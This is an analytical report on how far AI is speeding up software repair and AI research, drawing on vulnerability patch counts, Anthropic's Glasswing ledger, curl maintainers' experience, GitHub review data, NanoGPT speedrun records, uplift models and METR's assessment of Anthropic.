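Microsoft's figures are more relevant to repair because they count released fixes. Microsoft averaged about 100 a month before June 2026, according to Talos. It then released at least 570 in July and 974 in September (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Plugs Nearly 1,000 Security Holes*, 2026). In October it released more than 1,400, which is more than it had fixed in any full year before 2026 (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). In November it released 1,093 (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

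Microsoft's capacity to fix flaws must therefore have grown much larger, unless the new flaws are much easier to fix. Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix them, but the company may also have moved staff to the work. The monthly totals don't include report dates or unfixed flaws, so outsiders can't use them to calculate repair times. Customers may also install the fixes later, because corporate security teams often have to test updates first and are struggling with the volume.

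### Anthropic's ledger

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its Claude models to find vulnerabilities in important software. It lists many of the open-source findings in a public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's count of the ledger's November 2 version: 217 flaws marked as fixed, 4,866 more reported to maintainers, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. By this count, maintainers had fixed 4% of the flaws reported to them.

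Anthropic's dashboard gives a higher figure for the same date, with 629 patched out of 5,087 reported, or 12% (Anthropic, 2026). KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) found that VulnCheck had counted only entries with the status "fixed", whereas Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. The 12% is therefore the better estimate, but it is still censored, because many of the reports are recent and may still be patched. In May the dashboard listed 97 patched out of 1,596 reported, or 6% (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*), so the share patched doubled while the number of reports more than tripled.

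VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings between September and November but only 15 fixes. This comparison makes repair look slower than it is, because Anthropic had reported only 5,087 of its 37,966 findings, and maintainers can't fix flaws they don't know about. The main delay is the human review that comes before reporting, which Anthropic calls "the rate limiting step". Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 findings.

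Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines duplicates as flaws that match another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck instead interprets the rise in duplicates, from 2 to 1,670 by its count, as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first. After Anthropic removed flaws it had counted twice, its November total for reported flaws was lower than October's. An analyst who didn't know about this correction could mistake the drop for a slowdown in reporting.

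### What maintainers say about AI reports

Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that curl received three or four security reports a week in September 2025, and that most did not identify real security problems. In the October 24, 2026 issue of his newsletter, *Daniel's week*, he described about 10 new reports a day during one stretch of that month.

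The reports have also become more accurate. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) rejects the term "AI slop" because the reports are "typically accurate and correct", though too wordy. Engineers at the security firm Aisle used AI tools to find 35 published curl vulnerabilities in about a year, and Aisle employees wrote several dozen commits for the project. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) says this cooperation helped curl find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever before.

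The curl project published 24 vulnerabilities with its October 14 release, after a cycle of six weeks instead of the usual eight, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of October 16, 2026. Ten days after the release, it had another 13 confirmed vulnerabilities. Because curl publishes fixes with releases, confirmed vulnerabilities build up between releases, so an analyst should compare backlogs at the same point in the cycle. Part of the increase in fixes came from people working more. Stenberg spent a Saturday on the reports, and he describes all the key maintainers as strained and overloaded in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026).

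A bug report can describe a real flaw but be wrong about how dangerous it is. curl had asked to join Anthropic's scanner, which sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once on November 5. VulnCheck reports that of the 34 made public, maintainers had decided 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed nine. Anthropic's outside reviewers had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked, but maintainers have to check the scanner's findings themselves. Maintainers also apply a stricter test. Stenberg, for example, complains about AI reports of bugs that depend on combinations of settings nobody is likely to use.

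In response to the flood of reports, curl has since October 26 asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws as public GitHub issues instead of through a private service. Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*, explains that maintainers label each suspected vulnerability "vuln:ASSESS" and remove the label once they have judged it, so outsiders can time assessment and repair separately. But the number of security issues on curl's GitHub page will jump from that date simply because the reports have moved there.

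There is much less evidence for the Linux kernel. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) links to a message on a kernel mailing list as an example of the high-quality reports that have replaced "mostly slop". Anthropic's dashboard also lists published kernel flaws, including two that let an ordinary user gain extra control over a machine. These examples show that AI can find real kernel flaws, but Anthropic chose them, and they don't show how many false reports kernel maintainers receive.

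### Reading reports, backlog and repair time together

The studies of agent adoption by Demirer, He, Agarwal and their colleagues measured output or code quality, not the time from report to fix. The VS Code team closed almost three times as many issues in early 2026 as a year earlier, but issues can be closed without a fix. Researchers could measure how agents affect the time to fix bugs by comparing survival curves for projects that adopted them with those for similar projects that didn't. Until then, an analyst can look at three trends together.

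| Valid reports | Backlog | Share fixed within 30 days | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Stable or falling | Rising | Faster repair |
| Rising | Rising | Falling | Reports outpace repairs, which may still have sped up |
| Stable | Falling | Rising | Faster repair, more staff or easier bugs |
| Falling | Falling | Rising | Less work to do |

The first combination is the best evidence of uplift if the team hasn't grown or worked longer hours, the bugs are as hard as before, and the fixes last. The second combination doesn't rule out uplift, as the queue example shows. In that case, the analyst should check whether each developer fixes more confirmed bugs of the same severity per hour than before.

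Public records rarely include the hours people worked, and it can be unclear whose hours to count. At curl, Aisle's employees wrote some of the code, so dividing the total number of fixes by only the regular maintainers' hours would overstate how much AI sped them up.

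## Reading the repositories of AI developers

Most of the evidence so far concerns software in general. AI developers may differ from other programmers because they tend to adopt AI tools early, and their work is what matters for automated AI research. Some of that work is in public repositories, including those of training libraries, which contain the code for teaching a model from data, and inference engines such as llama.cpp, which run a trained model. Laboratories also publish tools such as OpenAI's Codex.

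### Choosing the projects

An analyst who starts from today's famous AI projects will find fast growth whether or not AI speeds anyone up. Few people in 2024 had heard of the projects that have 50,000 stars in 2026, and the sample leaves out projects that looked just as promising in 2024 but later failed. Funding also adds to measured growth, because a company that raised $100 million in 2025 will probably have more developers in 2026. Hiring can distort even data on individuals, because a volunteer has more hours to spend on her project once a company employs her to maintain it. To limit these errors, the analyst can choose projects by what people knew at the start of the period and keep the ones that later failed.

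*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors question AI developers to check that they understand the work they are responsible for. To see whether human review was declining, the paper studied 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations. It included all 1,278 public repositories from 179 specialised AI developers, but only the 857 repositories about AI from 45 larger organisations, such as Google and Microsoft.

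The sample of organisations draws on lists such as Epoch AI's notable models and TechCrunch's round-up of AI companies that raised at least $100 million in 2025. For some lists, organisations also needed a repository with at least 1,000 stars. The sample therefore favours organisations that became well known or raised money after the baseline, the first quarter of 2024. It also excludes organisations with almost no AI markers, to avoid those that hide AI use. This exclusion also removes organisations that don't use AI, which raises the measured share of AI work.

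The researchers compared the baseline with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. They counted merges, reviews and comments only from each pull request's first eight weeks, so that old and new requests had equal time to accumulate them. Merged pull requests rose from about 54,000 in the baseline quarter to 162,000 in the last one.

Most of that growth came from projects that were new or had been nearly inactive in 2024. In the part of the data used to study review, merged pull requests rose 2.9-fold, from 50,406 to 145,044. In the 332 repositories with at least five pull requests in every quarter studied, they rose by only 48%, from 46,650 to 69,197. Across the whole sample, the number of human authors roughly quadrupled, from 9,571 to 37,897, while pull requests per author went from 6.9 to 6.7. The totals are therefore not evidence of uplift, though newcomers may lower the average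 enough to hide a gain among established developers, as on GitHub as a whole.

Developers also proposed more work that projects did not accept. The share of pull requests merged within eight weeks fell from 75% to 57%. Some of the unmerged requests may have been poor, and others may have been waiting for a reviewer.

### Code per regular contributor

To measure change among established developers, Bodkin and colleagues followed 337 regular contributors. Each had a formal role in at least one project, opened at least five pull requests in every quarter studied, and averaged at least ten per quarter. The median number of lines submitted per contributor rose from 6,260 in the first quarter of 2024 to 17,720 in the second quarter of 2026, an increase of 183% (95% confidence interval 110% to 264%). This is the change in the group's median, which may differ from a typical contributor's own increase.

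By the second quarter of 2026, about 17% of pull requests in the sample had an AI marker, up from 3% in late 2025. No pull request from early 2024 matched the search, which suggests that false matches are rare. But 17% is a lower bound on the share written with AI. Bodkin and colleagues cite statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

Hidden AI use makes the comparison between regular contributors hard to interpret. Among the 202 who had AI markers on some of their work, median output rose by 202%. Among the other 135, it rose by 132%. If those 135 worked without AI, AI multiplied the lines written by only about 1.3 (3.02 ÷ 2.32), and something else caused most of the growth. That ratio ranges from 1.3 to 1.5 under the other four definitions of a regular contributor that the researchers tried. If many of the 135 used AI without leaving a marker,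 the effect could be much larger, and the data fit both explanations.

All of those definitions require activity in all four quarters, which favours people whose output grew. They exclude someone who opened 20 pull requests in early 2024 and then moved into management, but may include someone who opened five and later became a full-time maintainer. Only about 7% of the 4,924 people with a formal role in these projects met the main definition. The result applies to developers who stayed busy for more than two years, at organisations that were often growing fast.

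Lines of code also exaggerate the gain. The count adds insertions to deletions and includes program-generated files, though it is capped at 20,000 lines per pull request. Data on human-reviewed pull requests imply that their average size rose from about 370 lines to 630. If regular contributors' pull requests grew by the same proportion, these contributors produced 2.8 times as many lines by opening roughly 1.7 times as many pull requests. This estimate is crude because it mixes averages with medians and covers different groups of people, and it includes the effect of any extra hours the contributors worked. It is still a better starting point for estimating uplift than the 183% increase in lines.

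### Accounts that merge hundreds of pull requests

Bodkin and colleagues treated 42 accounts separately because each had merged at least 300 pull requests in one of the quarters, or nearly five per working day. They call the owners "fleet operators" and assume these owners use automation to submit so much work. The accounts' share of merged pull requests rose from 4.7% to 15.2%, enough to distort an average across the whole sample.

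A high volume of pull requests doesn't prove that AI did the work. Thirteen of the accounts were already active in early 2024, and scripts that update version numbers can produce hundreds of pull requests without a language model. The researchers did not examine what the requests contained.

The rule may also remove some of the people whom AI has sped up most. A developer who used agents to go from 80 merged pull requests a quarter to 320 would count as a fleet operator in every quarter, including the quarter before she had agents. Adding a few dozen such people to the 337 regular contributors would probably not change the median much. But an analyst who wants to know how much work AI makes possible at the extreme should study these accounts individually.

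### Human review

The table compares human review in early 2024 with June 2026. The middle two rows are calculated from the totals that Bodkin and colleagues published. The first three columns leave out the high-volume accounts.

| Measure | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI marker | June 2026, AI marker | June 2026, high-volume accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests with a human review | 77% | 79% | 71% | 20% |
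| Lines per reviewed pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 | 732 |
| Human comments per reviewed pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 0.59 |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 | 0.80 |

Comments per 1,000 lines fell to 46% of the baseline for unmarked work and 36% for AI-marked work. Bodkin and colleagues say this may mean that reviewers are paying less attention. But comments per reviewed pull request fell by only about a quarter, to the same number with and without an AI marker. Most of the decline per line comes from larger pull requests. The decline exaggerates the loss of oversight if the extra lines are wordy or generated code that needs little discussion, but if they contain new logic, reviewers are checking each part less closely.

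The count also leaves out comments by AI reviewers and the summary text of human reviews. A person may comment less on a change after an AI reviewer has caught the obvious mistakes.

Reviewers don't seem to have skipped AI-marked work in particular. In the pooled data, the review rate for AI-marked work was typically about 8 percentage points below that for unmarked work. Giving more weight to projects with more core developers removed the gap, so it probably comes from differences between projects. Much of the decline in human review for high-volume accounts has a similar explanation. Humans reviewed about half of these accounts' merged pull requests in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026, but the June 2026 figure was 44% in repositories that were active throughout the period.

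### A fixed target

Public contests measure technical progress more directly than counts of code or pull requests, because they record how well a method works. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on web text that it has not trained on. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and a loss of 3.28 means that the model gives the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 1 in 27 (e^3.28 ≈ 27).

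Splitting work into more commits or writing longer code can't improve a time in this contest, but a tiny change gets credit for all the time it saves. One record came from lowering a single setting from 30 to 15, which cut the training time from 214 seconds to 204. Measured by commits, that change would count the same as a corrected typo. Each record comes with its code, so other people can run it and check the time.

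The fastest published time is 6.7 seconds, which Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, announced on October 28. The contest began in May 2024 at 45 minutes, so the time has fallen about 400-fold in 29 months. The pace was very uneven:

| Period | Time at the end | Speedup within the period |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 180 seconds | 15-fold |
| January 2025 to March 2026 | 86 seconds | 2.1-fold |
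| March to October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | 13-fold |

After the first period, some observers thought the contest had reached its limit, according to a comment on *how the nanogpt speedrun wr dropped by 20 in 3 months*. Most later records cut the time by less than 2%, but one of the two latest cut it from 67.6 to 39.9 seconds, and the other, Brunborg's, cut it to 6.7.

Brunborg's method uses the machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On famous passages in the test text, such as one from *Moby-Dick*, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, while the record model's loss is 0.03 to 0.19. But most of the gain comes from ordinary repeated phrases.

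This is a real improvement by the contest's measure, but a fixed target can also mislead, because contributors look for whatever lowers this particular score on this particular machine. A large model may gain much less from such a table, because it memorises more of its training data. One idea also had a larger proportional effect than all the earlier records since January 2025 combined, so a sudden jump in the record is weak evidence that research in general has sped up.

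### How much of the progress AI made

METR (2026) classified the 77 records set up to March 2026. The official history credits four of them jointly to an AI system and a human. All four systems were built specifically for machine-learning research, unlike general coding agents such as Claude Code. The table combines METR's descriptions with the times in Brunborg's list.

| Record | AI system | Change | Cut in training time |
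|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge | Better coordination between chips and adjusted connections between layers | 1.2% |
| 60 | Locus | Combined several steps of the loss calculation | 0.9% |
| 69 | Aster | More efficient use of memory | 0.5% |
| 72 | Station | Higher minimum learning rate, and shorter texts in part of training | 1.3% |

Together, the four AI-credited records cut the time by about 4%. All 46 records from number 32 to number 77 cut it by 46%, from 159.4 to 86.1 seconds. On a logarithmic scale, which lets successive gains add up, the four account for about 6% of the improvement since the first of them. *Aster* (2026) reports a larger gain of 1.6% for its system, but compares it with an older record of 96.8 seconds. Other contributors had brought the time down to 92.1 seconds by the time Aster's record entered the official history.

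Credits in the official history, like attribution markers, give only a minimum for AI use, because contributors may have used coding agents without crediting them. However, the human partners on the four records that credit AI may have done much of the thinking. METR judged the ideas in all four to be shallow or moderate, but found recent human records fairly similar. Station also discovered that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. There is no equivalent count for later records, although a post by Wang (2026) credits AI work at Recursive, a start-up pursuing self-improving AI, with a 3% gain in June.

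AI has progressed quickly on tasks of this kind. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce past records. Agents using models such as R1 and o3-mini struggled to match the human speedups, even with detailed explanations of the code changes.

Less than a year later, agents set records in a separate competition, the optimizer track. Contestants try to reach the target in the fewest training steps and may change only the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the model after each step) and a few related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work by Codex and Claude Code in spring 2026. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990. The two agents used about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 chip-hours, so part of their success came from trying far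 more variations than a person could manage by hand.

Human contributors later regained the lead. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 autonomous runs by 18 AI models. The best model, Claude Fable 5, got down to 2,726 steps after almost nine days, closing 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and the human record. The published percentages imply that the human record is about 2,600 steps. People may well have used AI to set that record, so the comparison measures what agents can do alone, not how much they speed people up.

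Record times generally don't show uplift, because nobody publishes the hours, failed attempts and computing power behind them. If twice as many people enter the contest, the record may fall faster even if nobody works faster. METR suggests starting agents from an earlier record and comparing their progress with what people achieved from the same point. That would allow a comparison of effort, provided the later solutions weren't in the agents' training data.

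### From a small model to large ones

The contest's early pace also exaggerates how fast researchers discover new methods, because most of the early gains came from bringing an old design up to date. METR breaks the 31-fold speedup up to March 2026 into a factor of 6.7 from existing techniques applied directly, 3.0 from existing techniques that contributors substantially modified, and 1.6 from ideas that originated in the contest. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* therefore spreads a gain of about 30-fold over the seven years since GPT-2, the 2019 model on which the contest is based, and finds that the computation needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Spreading the same gain over the contest's first 22 months would give a factor of more than six a year.

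Some ideas from the contest work in much larger models. Muon, an optimizer introduced in the third record, was later used to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. The same analysis found that the contest's improvements together brought only slightly smaller gains in a model with 1.5 billion parameters than in one with 124 million. But frontier models are far bigger, and Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, expects that some of the tricks won't carry over. The contest could also miss the most valuable discoveries. METR cites research in which the biggest efficiency gains came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale, and such an idea might look useless in a model as small as the contest's.

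The contest also fixes the training data and ends when the model predicts text well enough. Its results therefore don't measure progress in improving data, in the later training that teaches a model to reason or use tools, or in running a finished model more efficiently.

Researchers can check how well a record is likely to carry over to larger models by repeating it at several sizes. If a change saves 5% of training time at 124 million, 350 million and 1.5 billion parameters, it has a fair chance of helping a larger model. If the saving shrinks from 5% to 2% and then to nothing, the change probably helps only small models. The largest companies can continue this test at the sizes they train, but few outsiders can afford to.

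## Converting code output into research speedup

Unlike the NanoGPT contest, which measures results but not the effort behind them, figures on code per employee measure how much code people write but not how much research gets done. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures of this kind. To convert them into a research speedup, an analyst has to estimate how much of the extra code is useful, how much more researchers achieve with it, and how strongly progress depends on researchers' work rather than computing power.

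### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in a baseline period. The post gives that period as 2024 in one place and as 2021 to 2025 in another. These baselines can't both give a factor of eight, because output was flat until the end of 2024 and rose in 2025. METR researcher Kwa (2026) uses 2021 to 2024, which fits the company's chart.

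Anthropic attributes the eightfold rise to "the typical engineer", but Kwa describes the figure as total code divided by the number of contributors, meaning anyone who wrote code in the previous twelve months. A few very productive people can raise this average. According to Kwa, output per person was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. Output per person had risen eightfold, so the code not attributed to Claude amounted to as much as 1.6 times the old output per person. Anthropic's engineers probably don't write more code by hand than they used to. Anthropic explains that its attribution has gaps and that the remainder includes automatically generated code, so part of the eightfold rise may not come from engineers or agents. The company calls the eightfold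 figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

### Why research speeds up less than coding

Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week writing code and 20 hours on everything else, and AI makes the coding eight times faster. The same work now takes 2.5 + 20 = 22.5 hours instead of 40, so she works 1.78 times as fast. In general,

speedup = 1 / [(1 − c) + c/g]

where c is the share of time that went to coding and g is the factor by which coding gets faster. Even if coding took no time at all, the other 20 hours would remain, and she could never work more than twice as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has run into it already, since human review of code has become a bottleneck and employees have more new ideas than the company can pursue.

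Much of the other half of the work is waiting for experiments, which need chips, and deciding which experiments to run. AI is much better at carrying out a defined task than at choosing one. Anthropic tests each new model on making a small training program run faster. Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speedup in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The company also tested judgement, using 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. A Claude model judged Mythos Preview's suggested next step better than the researcher's in 64% of cases. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

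When AI makes code faster to write, people also use it for less valuable work. METR gives the example of a researcher who has AI build an interactive dashboard for her data. The time saved looks large compared with building the dashboard by hand, but she might never have done that. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not save the company four years of work, because nobody would have spent that long on them.

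### How shifting effort changes the result

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. Suppose every project needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of thinking, and coding takes half the time. Coding eight times faster would then raise the number of projects finished, and so the amount of code written, by a factor of 1.78. No coding speedup could more than double either one. Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, so its staff must be writing far more code for each hour of other work. Either the extra code partly replaces that other work, as when a researcher tries five versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to try, or much of it is worth little.

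Kwa's argument starts from the assumption that people divide their time sensibly, so that they write extra code only when it is worth the hours. In the simplest version, which economists call a Cobb–Douglas model, the uplift is

U = M^β

M is the factor by which code output rises, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is √8, or 2.83. A researcher in this model still spends half her week coding. She produces eight times as much code and the same amount of everything else, and her total output is worth 2.83 times as much as before. The uplift exceeds Amdahl's limit of 2 because extra code can substitute for other work. Kwa's uplift of 2.83 is equivalent to every researcher doing everything 2.83 times as fast, which is a stronger effect than having 2.83 times as many researchers.

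Kwa repeats the calculation for different values of the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily code can replace other work. σ is low when code is of little use without more thinking to go with it. For each σ, he calculates how much faster coding must have become to produce eight times as much code, and what the uplift would then be.

| σ | Implied speedup of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
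|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114-fold | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3-fold | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2-fold | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute, people move their time to other work as coding gets faster, so producing eight times as much code takes an enormous gain in coding speed, which frees nearly all their coding time. If code is a good substitute, people spend most of their time coding, and a much smaller gain is enough. The two effects cancel almost exactly when M is near 7.4 (e²), so the uplift is less stable for other values of M.

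Kwa considers values of σ below 0.5 implausible, because Anthropic's staff surely spend more than 17% of their time on coding and code probably hasn't become more than 23 times faster to write. The elasticity of about 0.25 in Demirer and colleagues' staged production model would require code to have become roughly 270 times faster to write.

Kwa fixes β, the share of researchers' time that coding took before AI, at 0.5, roughly the median of the values people told him were reasonable. He says a fuller analysis should vary it. The uplift depends far more on β than on σ. In the simple model, the uplift is about 1.9 if β is 0.3 and 4.3 if β is 0.7, and it is below 2 whenever β is less than a third. Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how its researchers spent their time in 2024.

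### Objections to the estimate

AI may also speed up routine code much more than critical code. Kwa models this by assuming that the speedup for critical code is the cube root of the speedup for routine code. If half of all coding time used to go to routine code, the eightfold rise implies that AI made routine code 23 times faster to write and critical code 2.8 times faster, which gives an uplift of 2.5. Varying that share from 30% to 90% gives uplifts between 2.3 and 2.7.

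Adjusting for wordier code lowers the estimate further. In METR's first trial, ten developers had tasks both with and without AI, and their pull requests added 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines with AI. Kwa's "sketchy" central estimate is that Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, which would make the real increase in code 4.4-fold and the uplift between 1.8 and 2.1.

Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than a factor of two, because output per person more than tripled between late 2025 and mid-2026, when AI was already writing most of the code. He concedes, though, that code may get wordier when people no longer have time to read it. There is some evidence for this at OpenAI. Bodkin and colleagues report that Daniel Selsam, a researcher there, has written that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore". A company could measure wordiness by having an AI system delete every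 unnecessary line from samples of old and new code, without changing what the programs do, and comparing how much each sample shrinks.

Nate Rush, who also worked on METR's first trial, agrees that an uplift above 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on one number. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 2.7-fold, which gives an uplift of 1.6 under the simple model.

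The assumption that people divide their time sensibly is the weakest part of the argument. Kwa infers from the large amount of code that code must be a good substitute for other work, but the same figures could mean that people write more code than they should, perhaps because it is fun or because colleagues can see it. A count of all merged code also mixes research with work on Claude Code and other products, which may help a company win customers without improving its next model.

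Kwa's own central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. He assumes that AI helps only with code, which makes the estimate too low. If AI also made the other half of the work 1.3 times as productive, the simple model's 2.83 would rise to 3.2.

### From uplift to the pace of progress

An uplift of 2.5 doesn't make AI research 2.5 times as fast, because researchers still share a limited number of chips. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research:

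research speedup = uplift^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

With computing power held fixed, an uplift of 2.5 gives a research speedup of about 1.7, and the simple model's uplift of 2.83 gives 1.8. Doubling the pace of research would take an uplift of 3.5. Kwa's estimate of an uplift above 2 is therefore consistent with Anthropic's statement a few months earlier that the acceleration of its overall progress was "well short of" a doubling, since uplift and overall progress are different measures.

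Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works back from a doubled pace of progress to the uplift needed to produce it, and gets a much larger number. Models improve through better methods and more computing power for training. If each used to supply half of the progress, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. She assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally in finding better methods, so the uplift must be the square of this speedup, between 4 and 9. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, and her very uncertain guess for the uplift needed by late 2026 is about 10.

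Depending on the assumptions about computing power, a doubled pace of progress could reflect an uplift of 3.5 or of 10. In Kwa's simple model, if AI helps only with coding, the first would require 12 times as much code per person and the second 100 times as much. These assumptions therefore matter more than any error in counting lines.

### METR's assessment at Anthropic

METR avoided this chain of conversions by estimating how fast Anthropic's models improved. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time on the study from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified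 tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR says the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to such tests. The tests are becoming too easy for the newest models, and METR is unsure how far progress on them carries over to less well-defined work.

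METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thinks factors other than AI contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one. Dividing 2 by 1.2 gives a research speedup of about 1.7. METR's low and high estimates of the change in pace, 1.3 and 3 times, would give speedups of about 1.2 and 2.1. Researchers already had some help from AI in the baseline period, so the speedup over working with no AI would be a little larger.

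This 1.7 matches the result of combining Kwa's central estimate with Greenblatt's formula. The agreement is only weak support for either result, because Kwa's estimate is for the second quarter of 2026 while METR's covers a year, and because Cotra's equally reasonable assumptions would turn Kwa's uplift into a much smaller speedup.

The evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report includes estimates of progress in methods, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can examine the index, but they have to trust METR on the 80%. Even the redacted evidence was not decisive, because much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided computing power between safety work and making models more capable. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal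 systems or unreleased models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

AI systems at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on their own, though staff described "signs of life". Bodkin and colleagues cite a company figure consistent with this, that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result.

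### Staff surveys and Anthropic's threshold

In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true uplift to have been somewhat lower. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the median estimate was twofold in February, with an earlier model. According to Cotra, staff informally estimated about twelvefold by late 2026. The estimates rose sixfold in less than a year, far more than METR's measure of progress, and METR's first trial showed that developers can badly misjudge AI's effect.

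METR had criticised such surveys before its November assessment. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research, but found the company's evidence for this inadequate. In METR's view, the staff survey was too small and poorly framed, and its questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the report considered only full automation, and not the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before then. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied heavily on evidence Anthropic had not made public.

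The August report had a clearer mismatch between its public and private versions, which Brinsa (2026) compares in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it called exceeding 2 "plausible". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. A reader of the public version could easily have assumed a much lower number.

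The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. By Cotra's summary, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, so the filing is not a second measurement that confirms METR's result.

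OpenAI publishes some similar figures. Bodkin and colleagues list measures of contributor productivity, experiment speed, researchers' use of coding agents, and how often agents succeed or need help. None of these is an estimate of the research speedup. OpenAI's statement that AI writes at least 75% of its new code isn't enough to calculate the speedup either. A 75% share means total output has quadrupled if people still write as much code by hand as they used to, but hasn't changed if they write a quarter as much.

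### What companies measured and what analysts inferred

| Figure | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per person at Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the old level | Count of lines |
| Growth of Anthropic's capabilities index since October 2025 | 1.9 times the old rate | Model scores and a fitted trend |
| Output with Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 4 times output without AI | Staff opinion |
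| Uplift from coding agents, mid-2026 (Kwa) | about 2.5 | Inferred from the count of lines |
| AI's share of the acceleration (METR) | about 80% | METR's judgement, mostly from redacted evidence |
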